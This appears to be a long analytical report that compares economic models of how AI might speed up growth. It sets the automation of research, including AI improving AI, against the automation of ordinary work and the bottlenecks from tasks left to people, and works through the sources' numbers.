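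A larger economy can also afford more research, as it does in the model of Korinek and colleagues. The effect is weak over a few years because TFP growth is low to start with. If GDP is 5% larger, TFP growth rises from 1% a year to 1.05% at most. But this happens even if nobody decides to favour research, as long as research keeps its share of spending.

Discoveries can also add workers. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that an AI worker needs, the same data centre can run twice as many. The algorithm is an idea and the extra workers are labour, so it would be hard to say which had raised output. Economists had a similar difficulty with computers long before AI. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a better computer is like having two of the old ones or like giving its user more hours in the day. They answer that it makes machines more productive at the tasks they already do, but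 doesn't make people better at the tasks people still do.

Jones described two scenarios in a talk in May 2026, and in the more optimistic one these links form a loop. Better algorithms produce virtual remote workers, who become billions of research assistants. These assistants invent better chips and robots, and the robots take over physical tasks that remote workers couldn't do. The large estimates for remote work and the small ones for research both omit this loop. Epoch AI says its calculation excludes the extra technology that AI researchers might produce, and may therefore be too low. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, new ideas don't improve AI, and the researchers say their figures for innovation are likely a lower bound.

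## The view that automated research would drive the acceleration

If better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers, and those researchers find better algorithms, research could keep speeding up without any more people. Those who expect automated research to transform the economy rely heavily on this loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is likely even without the loop, because AI labour is already growing so fast.

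### From AI labour to three centuries in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI labour grows 25-fold a year. They get this number by multiplying two trends. The first is that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), and less than three years later a model that did better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. The second is that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If AI companies used both gains only to run more copies of an equally able model, they could run 25 times as many each year.

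MacAskill and Moorhouse think an estimate of 25-fold growth a year is too low, because companies can also use the gains to make each AI copy smarter. They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort. That figure is the ratio of two growth rates, 2,400% a year and 4% a year, and doesn't mean that science would go 600 times faster.

Their next step is parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. They expect it within two decades and think it could come well within one. Even very fast growth in AI research effort adds little to total research effort until AI nears parity, but after that AI soon accounts for most of it. If there were 100,000 AI systems as good as expert human researchers, and their number grew 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers after 17 months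 and its eight billion people after three and a half years.

The last step uses the idea production function to turn research effort into technology. With a parallelisation parameter λ of ¾ and a difficulty parameter β of 2.4, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that TFP rises to about 50 times its starting level in the decade after parity. At the 1.25% a year they treat as normal, the same rise would take more than 300 years.

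### The growth rate behind the calculation

In a technical note, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they based that result on fivefold growth a year, the rate in their conservative scenario, rather than 25-fold. In that scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing by the time of parity, and no feedback loop speeds up work on algorithms. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year and about ten-million-fold in a decade. (Their main text at one point gives ten-billion-fold for the conservative case, which doesn't match their table.) They estimate that a century of progress in a decade takes about a 600-fold rise in effort, or 10,000-fold with a generous allowance for equipment shortages and slow experiments, so the rise in even the conservative scenario is far larger than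 needed.

Solving their equation for continuous growth puts TFP at about 33 times its starting level, or 280 years of progress. This is somewhat smaller than their answer, but the difference hardly matters to the argument.

A more serious doubt concerns MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that ten times as much effective training (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) makes a given level of ability about ten times cheaper to run. One of the two studies they cite in support implies a gain of only about three times, because the saving grows with the square root of effective training. If the gain is only threefold, AI effort in the conservative scenario would grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of fivefold.

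The table solves their equation for all three growth rates. It starts at parity and counts human and AI researchers together.

| Growth of AI research effort | Years of progress in the first year | Pace after one year | Years of progress in ten years | Pace after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold a year | 2 | 3 times normal | 180 | 29 times normal |
| 5-fold a year | 2 | 4 times normal | 280 | 40 times normal |
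| 25-fold a year | 4 | 10 times normal | 660 | 80 times normal |

The claim of a century of progress in a decade holds even at the lowest growth rate. But the speed-up in the first year after parity is fairly modest in every row, and the pace reaches tenfold after about one year at best. The pace also levels off, because in this equation steady growth in effort eventually produces steady growth in technology. Sustaining a hundredfold pace would require effort to grow about 55-fold every year. So the argument supports a tenfold speed-up soon after parity and a speed-up of a few dozen times later on, but nothing close to a thousandfold one.

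Changing the form of the equation weakens the argument more than changing the growth rate does. In another note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which researchers first take on the work that many can do at once, and eventually have little left to do except wait for experiments. Each tenfold rise in effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. After a ten-million-fold rise, TFP grows by 19.6% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% they use as the normal rate in this version. They concede that with this equation "the case no longer seems clear".

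The claim is weaker than presented, because growth reaches 13 times its normal rate only at the end of the decade. If effort rises by the same percentage each year, the pace averages about seven times normal, which gives about 70 years of progress in the decade. This calculation also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would lower the figure further.

Nobody can tell from past data which equation to use. The effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, and MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the pattern of those decades to a ten-million-fold rise. Two equations that fit the 20-fold rise equally well can give very different predictions for the larger one.

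### What the heads of AI companies expect

Amodei's forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies would design experiments, invent new methods and direct laboratory robots or people, so he compares each one to a biologist and objects to seeing it as a tool for analysing biologists' data. The five to ten years begin only once such an AI exists. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further.

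Amodei bases the forecast on how biologists made their major discoveries in the past. A tiny number of people made most of them, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects also often began as cheap side projects. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, a larger number of able researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei believes there are hundreds still to be made.

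Amodei's evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Scientists who make one famous discovery also get more money, better students and better equipment, which may partly explain why they go on to make others. With CRISPR, biologists spent some of those 25 years establishing in the laboratory what the system does for bacteria, and more intelligence would have shortened that work less than it shortened the thinking. Amodei lists several such limits himself, and he already allows for them in his forecast that millions of copies working at superhuman speed would produce ten times the discoveries.

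Altman gives no such reasoning for his remark about a decade of research in a year or a month. But in the same blog post he describes two further feedback loops: income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may soon build other robots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that the change from AI could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, that would mean a larger change within about a decade. He was talking about society as a whole, so his "ten times" is not an estimate of how much research would speed up.

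All three men run companies that would profit if people believed them. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI.

### When research feeds on itself

The mathematician Irving John Good wrote in 1966 that an "ultra-intelligent machine" could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". That outcome depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a machine takes a year to double its own ability. If each further doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, progress slows down. If each takes 20% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into five years (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5). Economists call the end of those five years a singularity, the date at which output in the model becomes infinite. No real economy could produce infinite output, so something the model leaves out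 must stop the process by then.

Aschenbrenner had claimed that once AI can automate AI research, "that's enough" to set off intense feedback loops. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quoted the claim at the start of a talk and set out to test it. They published the resulting model as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. In it, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if

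fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI takes over in one part of the economy. Y stands for the production of ordinary goods and services, S for research on AI software, H for research on chips (hardware) and A for research on all other technology. Each r is the returns to research (λ divided by β) in one field. Capital's share of income is α, which is 0.4 in the small economy used earlier.

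To see where the condition comes from, suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how good the chips are, and how many chips the economy can afford, and the extra 1% affects all three.

- If AI does a share fS of software research, effort in that field rises by fS percent and software eventually improves by fS·rS percent.
- By the same reasoning, chips improve by fH·rH percent.
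- In ordinary production, the total amount of labour rises by fY percent, and so does output once firms have invested in more equipment.
- General technology improves by fA·rA percent. Better technology also leads firms to invest more, so output eventually rises by fA·rA/(1−α) percent. For the same reason, doubling technology in the small economy eventually raised output 3.2-fold.

Higher output pays for more chips in the same proportion, so the four effects add up to a second rise in AI labour. If the sum is 0.5, the original 1% rise leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total rise of 2%. If the sum is above 1, each rise is bigger than the one before. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put this condition in terms of money, writing that growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately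 returns more than a dollar in output.

### One case by hand

To use the condition, we need values for the returns to research. For chips, the β of 0.2 given earlier means rH is 5 (if λ is 1). For general technology, a β of 3.1 means rA is about 0.32. For software, a value of about 1 matches the published results. All three values are uncertain, especially the one for software.

Now suppose AI takes over 15% of human tasks everywhere. Ordinary production contributes 0.15 to the sum. Software research contributes 0.15 × 1, or 0.15, and chip research 0.15 × 5, or 0.75. General research contributes 0.15 × 0.32/0.6, or 0.08. The total is 1.13, so growth is explosive. Chip research supplies two thirds of it, and general research, which includes medicine, energy and nearly everything else people call science, supplies only 7%.

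The table gives the same sum for other cases, along with the dates from the simulations by Davidson and colleagues.

| Tasks that AI takes over | Sum | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|
| 8% everywhere | 0.60 | never |
| 13% everywhere | about 1 | threshold |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 9 years |
| 20% of chip research and nothing else | about 1 | threshold |
| All software research and nothing else | about 1 | threshold |
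| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 years |

(The main text of the May 2026 version swaps the dates for 15% and 20%. The order here follows the note to the paper's figure, and is the one that makes sense.)

Explosive growth therefore requires surprisingly little automation in this model, as long as that automation includes chip research. Automating a task there counts five times as much as automating one in ordinary production, though the column gives the figure as ten. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks everywhere, well short of the threshold for explosive growth, would double the long-run growth rate of output.

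Aschenbrenner's claim is a much closer call. Even if AI did all software research, the sum would only just reach 1, so a slightly lower rS would leave the loop too weak to sustain itself. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. It gives about 65% for the loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80% for the loop in which it helps produce more chips. These odds don't independently confirm the model, because Davidson works at Forethought and the piece relies on mathematical work by two of his co-authors, Halperin and Houlden.

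Even a software explosion would at first speed up only AI progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. The rest of science would benefit only as better AI systems were applied to it. An AI company's algorithms could improve three times as fast while cancer research continued at nearly its old speed.

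The same condition also partly supports the view that most of the gain would come from ordinary work. If AI did all ordinary production and no research, fY would be 1 and the sum would again be at the threshold. Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. They write that automating research would speed up the change but may not bring it about alone. Korinek is also one of the four researchers who developed the feedback model, so the two views are closer than their slogans suggest.

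### Why six years can beat nine

The sum shows whether growth explodes, but not when. Automating 20% of tasks everywhere gives a sum of 1.51, compared with 1.33 for automating all software research and 5% of everything else, but the singularity comes three years later. This is probably because software improves much faster than other technology. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. A large jump in software research therefore starts to have an effect within months. General technology improves by about 1% a year, so a similar jump there takes far longer to have an effect.

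Just above the threshold for explosive growth, each round of feedback is only slightly bigger than the last, so growth can take many decades to become dramatic. With 14% of tasks automated, a politician or investor might see nothing unusual for most of a career. The warning that explosive growth needs only 13% automation is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and when growth becomes dramatic depends on how far automation goes beyond that threshold.

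### What the model assumes

The main model assumes that tasks substitute fairly easily for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so the tasks left to people don't put an upper limit on output. With 13% of tasks automated, a millionfold increase in AI labour would raise total useful labour sixfold (1,000,000^0.13). If σ were below 1, the remaining tasks would limit output, and Davidson and colleagues say such bottlenecks are important. They also show that growth can still explode in that case if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but the result then depends on the speed of automation rather than on a threshold as low as 13%.

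Chip design gives some reason to doubt the simple version of this view. Engineers once laid out circuits by hand, but software has done most of that work for decades. By a raw count of tasks, automation in chip research may have passed 20% long ago without setting off an explosion. A defender of the model could fairly answer that its percentages cover only tasks people still do today, and that older software didn't replace workers in the way AI might. But engineers who no longer had to draw circuits moved on to problems that software couldn't solve, and something similar could happen when AI takes over the next 20%.

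The simulations also introduce all the automation at once and then hold it constant. The six years begin on the day AI does all software research and 5% of everything else, and the model doesn't predict when that day will come. Real automation would probably arrive gradually, so the feedback would start earlier but more weakly, and could keep strengthening as long as AI learned to do more tasks.

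Finally, the simulations start on a path that implies unrealistic rates of investment. Recent trends would soon require such rates if they continued. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a figure by which a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year, so spending has to grow about 2.4-fold a year to keep the trend going. If annual spending on AI chips started at 1% of output and output grew at its usual rate, spending would exceed the economy's entire annual output after a little over five years. The trend would have to break before then unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster, and the best-known simulation doesn't reach its singularity until about six years after it starts.

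## The view that automating ordinary work would matter more

Spending on AI chips can keep rising only if the economy that pays for them grows too, and AI that does ordinary work could supply that growth. Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument in response to the heads of AI companies, who mostly describe the benefits of AI as coming from research. Hassabis, for example, has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy".

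Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that fully automated research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. They also think AI could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. They therefore disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly about what would drive the acceleration. They claim that automating everything else would contribute more than automating research, both before and after AI can do all of a researcher's job.

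### Where past growth came from

US output per hour grew by 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett credit formal research with about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. Half of the 0.4 is based on a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that research financed by private firms added about 0.2 points a year to growth in total factor productivity.

The other half comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which studied how productivity responded to large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies. It concluded that government research accounts for a quarter of TFP growth in US business, and a quarter of 0.8 points is 0.2. A revised version from November 2024 lowered the share to a fifth, which would reduce the total to 0.36 points. The estimates cover the whole period since the Second World War, so applying them to the years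 since 1988 is an approximation.

Erdil and Barnett attribute most of the rest to capital deepening, better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. As a check, they compare US capital investment, about $5 trillion a year, with private research spending, about $1 trillion. That is the ratio to expect if capital deepening supplies 50% of growth and private research 10%.

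That check works only if spending reflects the full benefit of research, and firms have little reason to count the benefits that go to others. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140% to 210% on non-defence government research, while Korinek and colleagues assume that ordinary capital returns 11.5% a year before depreciation. If those figures are even roughly right, research has contributed little to growth partly because governments have funded so little of it.

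The accounting also treats capital deepening as a separate cause of growth, although much of it happens because technology improves. In the small economy used earlier, a 0.4% rise in technology eventually raises output per worker by 0.67% (0.4/0.6). If research is also credited with the capital deepening it causes, it supplied about a third of the growth in output per hour.

Korinek and colleagues give research even more credit. In their model of the economy without AI, all growth in output per worker comes from new ideas, and capital keeps pace. Bloom and colleagues likewise attribute all TFP growth to research, an assumption that Erdil and Barnett call unsupported. Research can therefore be credited with a fifth, a third or all of the same historical growth, depending on what one assumes would have happened to investment and management without new discoveries.

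### Twenty times the wages

To compare what AI could add, Erdil and Barnett use the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. For labour this is about 0.6, the exponent in the small economy. They think the figure for research is probably about a fifth of that, or 0.12. Bloom and colleagues' estimates would raise it to about 0.3, still only half the figure for labour.

Erdil and Barnett add that the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. This ratio is plausible. Labour receives about 60% of a US GDP of $29 trillion, or roughly $17 trillion, and a twentieth of that is just under $0.9 trillion. Firms spend about $1 trillion on research, but some of that goes on equipment, so the true ratio could well be above 20. They conclude that AI would create the most value by automating whatever the economy now pays the most for.

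This makes sense if AI multiplies every kind of labour by the same factor. It doesn't settle where one more AI worker would do the most good. Raising all labour by 1% takes about 20 times as many workers as raising research labour by 1%, yet by Erdil and Barnett's own figures it raises output only five times as much. A given number of workers would therefore eventually add about four times as much to output in research as elsewhere, or ten times as much with the estimates of Bloom and colleagues. (The advantage would be smaller in practice, because the new researchers would need equipment too.)

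But the gain from research comes slowly. With a β of 3.1 and normal growth of 1% a year, a small permanent rise in research effort takes about 22 years to have half of its effect. Most of the benefit also goes to people other than the firm that paid for the research. Erdil and Barnett's prediction that companies will put most of their AI into ordinary work is therefore better supported than their claim that AI would be most valuable there.

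### Which jobs AI would take over first

If AI could do research long before it could do accounting, the size of accountants' total wages would matter little in the meantime. Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order. A US government database lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that six of them, including writing papers and grant applications, need only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic, mathematics or code. Only one of these six is among the five most important tasks, which also include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies of disease.

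Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need reasoning alone, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. Much of the work required more than reasoning. They argue that by the time AI could do all of it, AI would already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs, so the public would live through several waves of job losses before science sped up dramatically.

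Their labels are rough guesses, as they say themselves, and research isn't the only work that needs more than reasoning. An AI remote worker could by definition do the tasks that need a computer, and nurses and builders have plenty of physical tasks too. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites a study that ranked 11 groups of jobs by their exposure to language models and put scientists and researchers at the top. But exposure means only that a model could help with many of a job's tasks, so a highly exposed job may still need a person.

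Research may also suit an unreliable AI better than most jobs do. A mathematician who is brilliant once a week and careless the rest of the time could still have a good career, but a surgeon like that would endanger patients. An AI that occasionally has superb ideas might therefore be useful in research before any firm would trust it with routine work such as payroll. This advantage is greatest where ideas are easy to check, as with mathematical proofs, and smaller in fields like drug development, where testing ideas is expensive.

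AI companies also have reasons to automate their own research first. They understand the work, have detailed records of it, pay their researchers very high salaries, and face few rules about who may do it. If early AI workers are expensive to run, replacing highly paid staff will be one of the few profitable uses.

Erdil and Barnett reply that automating AI research alone would probably have limited effects. If researchers were the only input, they think a self-sustaining loop in software would be about as likely as not. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If researchers and computing power substitute for each other no better than labour and capital do in US manufacturing, the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of how well the two substitute in AI research. They say little about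 automating chip research, the strongest loop in Davidson and colleagues' model, beyond arguing that making more chips would require AI throughout the supply chain.

### Cures, weapons and what counts as research

Even if broad automation adds more to GDP, research might matter more for things that GDP largely doesn't measure, such as cures and military power. A government that fears a rival might automate research on weapons, chips and cyberattacks first, because a small lead in those areas could matter more than a large gain in consumer goods.

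Erdil and Barnett can't defend their view by limiting it to GDP, because they also predict that automating work outside research will be the main way AI speeds up medicine and technology. Barnett argues that inventing something and bringing it into use takes infrastructure, tools and a great deal of supporting labour as well as formal research. Developing a new drug, for example, takes people to build the laboratory, make the glassware and deliver the samples. If machines did that work cheaply, the drug could arrive sooner without any more scientists.

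This is a good answer, but it makes the claim harder to test. A nurse who takes blood samples in a drug trial could count as a research worker or as ordinary labour, and the choice affects which kind of automation appears to matter more. Growth models can directly address Barnett's more precise version of the claim, that automating research alone would raise output much less than automating labour broadly.

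### Machines that can build machines

In the small economy, ten times the capital gives only 2.5 times the output (10^0.4), because the same number of people work with ten times the machines. But ten times as many machines wear out each year. If technology doesn't improve, all investment eventually goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops.

Trammell and Korinek show what changes when machines can do everything that workers do. In the simplest case, output is

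Y = a × K + b × L

where a is what one unit of capital produces in a year and b is what one worker produces. Ten times the machines now make ten times as much as before, including ten times as many new machines. Once machines do most of the work, the capital stock grows at a rate of

s × a − d

where s is the share of output that the economy invests and d is the share of capital that wears out each year.

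Suppose the economy invests a quarter of its output each year and 5% of its capital wears out. If a machine produces its own value in a year (a = 1), capital and output grow by 20% a year. If it produces half its value, they grow by 7.5%, and if it produces 0.3 of its value, they grow by 2.5%. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, today's US capital stock, most of which isn't robots, produces about 0.29 of its value a year even with people's help. Automating production therefore brings dramatic growth only if the machines that replace people are cheap for what they produce. Trammell and Korinek exclude the case in which machines reproduce very slowly.

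If technology also raises a, growth accelerates slowly. When a starts at 1 and increases by 1% per year, growth takes 50 years to rise from 20% to 36%.

Land and minerals limit this process, because machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek show that, with a fixed population, long-run growth is then

growth of output = growth of TFP / (1 − share of income going to capital)

where capital includes the machines that replace workers. The table applies this formula with TFP growth of 1% a year. The last row is Trammell and Korinek's case, in which natural resources receive 5% of income. The first two rows use the small economy, in which half of all labour happens at a computer, and leave land out.

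| What machines can do | Share of income going to capital | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| What they do now | 40% | 1.7% |
| All computer work as well | 70% | 3.3% |
| All work | 95% | 20% |

AI remote workers belong in the middle row. They would double the growth rate if people still did all the physical work, and even that assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Growth of 20% would also require robots. The finding that automating production would transform growth therefore supports Erdil and Barnett only if broad automation eventually includes physical work, as they expect.

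Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines that can do all human work are possible at any price, rising wages will in time make them worth buying, even if their price doesn't fall. Faster progress in AI would make this happen sooner.

### Automating research but not production

Suppose instead that machines do all the research while people remain essential to production. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, which improve technology further. Trammell and Korinek put the returns to research at about a third, so each round of feedback is a third as big as the last, and an initial 1% improvement grows to 1.5%. Long-run growth rises by half, for example from 1% a year to 1.5%.

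The loop could be stronger. A study that Trammell and Korinek cite argues that researchers' average ability has fallen as their numbers have grown, which makes extra research look less productive than it is. AI companies could avoid that decline by copying their best model. Without the decline, the returns to research would be about three fifths, still too low for explosive growth.

However, the long-run rate leaves out a potentially large burst on the way there. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months.

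The idea production function, again with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, converts their estimate into years of progress. If the doubling continued for five years and every chip ran a researcher, those five years would bring about 40 years of progress. If only a tenth of the chips did research, the total would be about 11 years. The size of the burst depends heavily on how companies use their chips, and Erdil and Barnett expect most chips to go to ordinary work.

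Trammell and Korinek raise a possibility similar to Barnett's argument. Research may depend on information that comes only from making and using things. If so, even a large number of "virtual Einsteins" would not have enough of it unless the wider economy grew. But they note that automated researchers could also speed up the invention of machines that do all other work. A burst that would otherwise have been temporary could then lead to permanently faster growth, and automating research would have caused it even if most of the later gains came from production.

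### Growth of 15% with little faster science

The September 2026 Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek and colleagues shows how far automating ordinary work could raise growth within a few years. Its three scenarios differ in how much work AI can do by the start of 2030, how much of that work firms give it and how much more productive it makes them. All shares of work in the table weight tasks by what people earned for doing them before AI.

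| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
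| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could do 14% of work and firms used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI has to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years. The gain in GDP in that scenario ranges from 21%, if investors supply little extra capital in response to higher returns, to 43%, if they supply any amount at the usual return.

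The 15.4% growth rate is for a single year in which AI is spreading very quickly. The model covers only computer work and leaves out advances in robotics, so this source of growth would weaken as AI ran out of new tasks to take over. Korinek and colleagues don't extend the scenarios beyond 2030.

Research speeds up in the model, but only because a richer economy can afford more of it. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows nearly eight times as fast as it would without AI, while the stock of ideas grows only 1.2 times as fast. Faster growth in ideas contributes at most about 0.35 of the 13.4 extra percentage points of GDP growth. An economy could therefore grow much faster while science continued at close to its old pace.

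This supports Erdil and Barnett only to a limited extent, because Korinek and colleagues assumed how much AI would do and how productive it would be. Any benefit from AI speeding up AI research is already part of the assumed productivity gain, so automated research could account for much of the 15% without being counted under ideas.

Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 US adults has a similar limitation. Respondents said which of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. When the researchers convert the answers into inputs for the model, they give that discovery the same weight as a small firm's monthly bookkeeping.

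## The view that tasks left to people would keep growth slow

Even in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people still do most of the economy's work in 2030. Charles Jones, one of those colleagues, thinks the work left to people will decide how fast the economy can grow. He made this argument with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in a 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as a form of automation. As Charles Jones and Tonetti summarise it, the paper allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research, but emphasises that bottlenecks may hold growth back.

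### Why the slowest task sets the pace

In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, and people want bread and nursing only in a fixed ratio of one loaf to each hour of nursing. At first, a loaf takes an hour to bake, so 50 people bake and 50 nurse. Bakers then become 10% more productive every year, while nurses' productivity stays the same.

| | Loaves per baker per hour | Share of workers who nurse | Total output | Growth of output |
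|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 50% | 1 | 5% a year |
| After 24 years | 10 | 91% | 1.82 | 0.9% a year |
| After 48 years | 100 | 99% | 1.98 | 0.1% a year |

After 48 years, hardly anyone needs to bake. If everyone earns the same wage, nursing takes up 99% of spending, so further progress in baking adds almost nothing to output. However good the bakers become, output never quite doubles, and its growth falls towards zero, the rate at which nursing improves. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. It also occurs when the proportions aren't fixed. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, the ceiling would be 2.7 times the starting output instead of 2, and nursing would still take up 96% of spending after 48 years.

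American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. In a passage that Conversable Economist (2026) quotes, Jones points out that many of these inventions also automated part of research, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. In his May 2026 talk, he suggested a pessimistic reading, that the great inventions kept growth from slowing and AI may simply be the next one.

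### How automation makes up for slow tasks

Growth could continue as people hand more tasks over to machines. Suppose 100 workers do 100 essential tasks, one each, and machines take over 50 of them. If machines are plentiful and the freed workers move to the other 50 tasks, each of those tasks has two workers, and output doubles. If machines then take over 25 of the remaining 50, output doubles again, even though no one has become better at any task. With σ at 0.3, each halving of the tasks left to people would multiply output by about 2.7.

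Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had kept buying better machines but used them only for tasks that machines already did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then.

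In their account, a firm gains nothing at first from replacing a worker with a machine, because it switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. A firm that replaces an accountant with an equally expensive AI system might therefore see little benefit in the first year and a large one after ten.

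### Two forecasts from one loop

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a feedback loop fitted to this history. In their model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to the stock of ideas. A 1% rise in that stock makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines about 4% better. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Researchers buy the same goods as everyone else, so automating production also automates research.

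Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two sets of numbers in the March 2026 version of their paper. In the first, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks can never be automated. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year, which the real economy hasn't sustained, so it makes more sense to read the forecast as an explosion about 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve that quickly.

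These figures are still changing. The gain was 19% in Jones's slides from February 2026, 13% in the March paper and 15% in his May slides. The May slides also raise projected growth in the computer case to 13% a year by 2040. The first forecast has stayed modest throughout.

Whether machines can eventually do every task makes little difference to the first forecast for a long time. Jones and Tonetti compare a case in which people must always do 3% of tasks with one in which machines take over all of them, and the two paths look the same for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but otherwise falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Even with this permanent limit, if the share of tasks left to people fell from 19% to 3%, concentrating workers on the remaining tasks would raise output about 14-fold.

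Jones's view therefore allows for very large effects from AI. In the May talk he said he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* also argues that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, even as they delay its benefits. Faster growth requires machines to take over almost every task that limits output, but a hacker using AI to bring down the financial system has to break only one link.

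### How close the slow forecast is to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of their loop in one number, which plays the same role as the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth. In this report's notation it is

strength = r × (p + m × k/(1 − k))

where r is the returns to research, p and m are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas rises by 1%, and k is the share of income that goes to capital in the long run. The improvement in machines counts in proportion to k because it helps only with the tasks that machines do. Dividing by 1 − k allows for the extra machines that a richer economy can buy.

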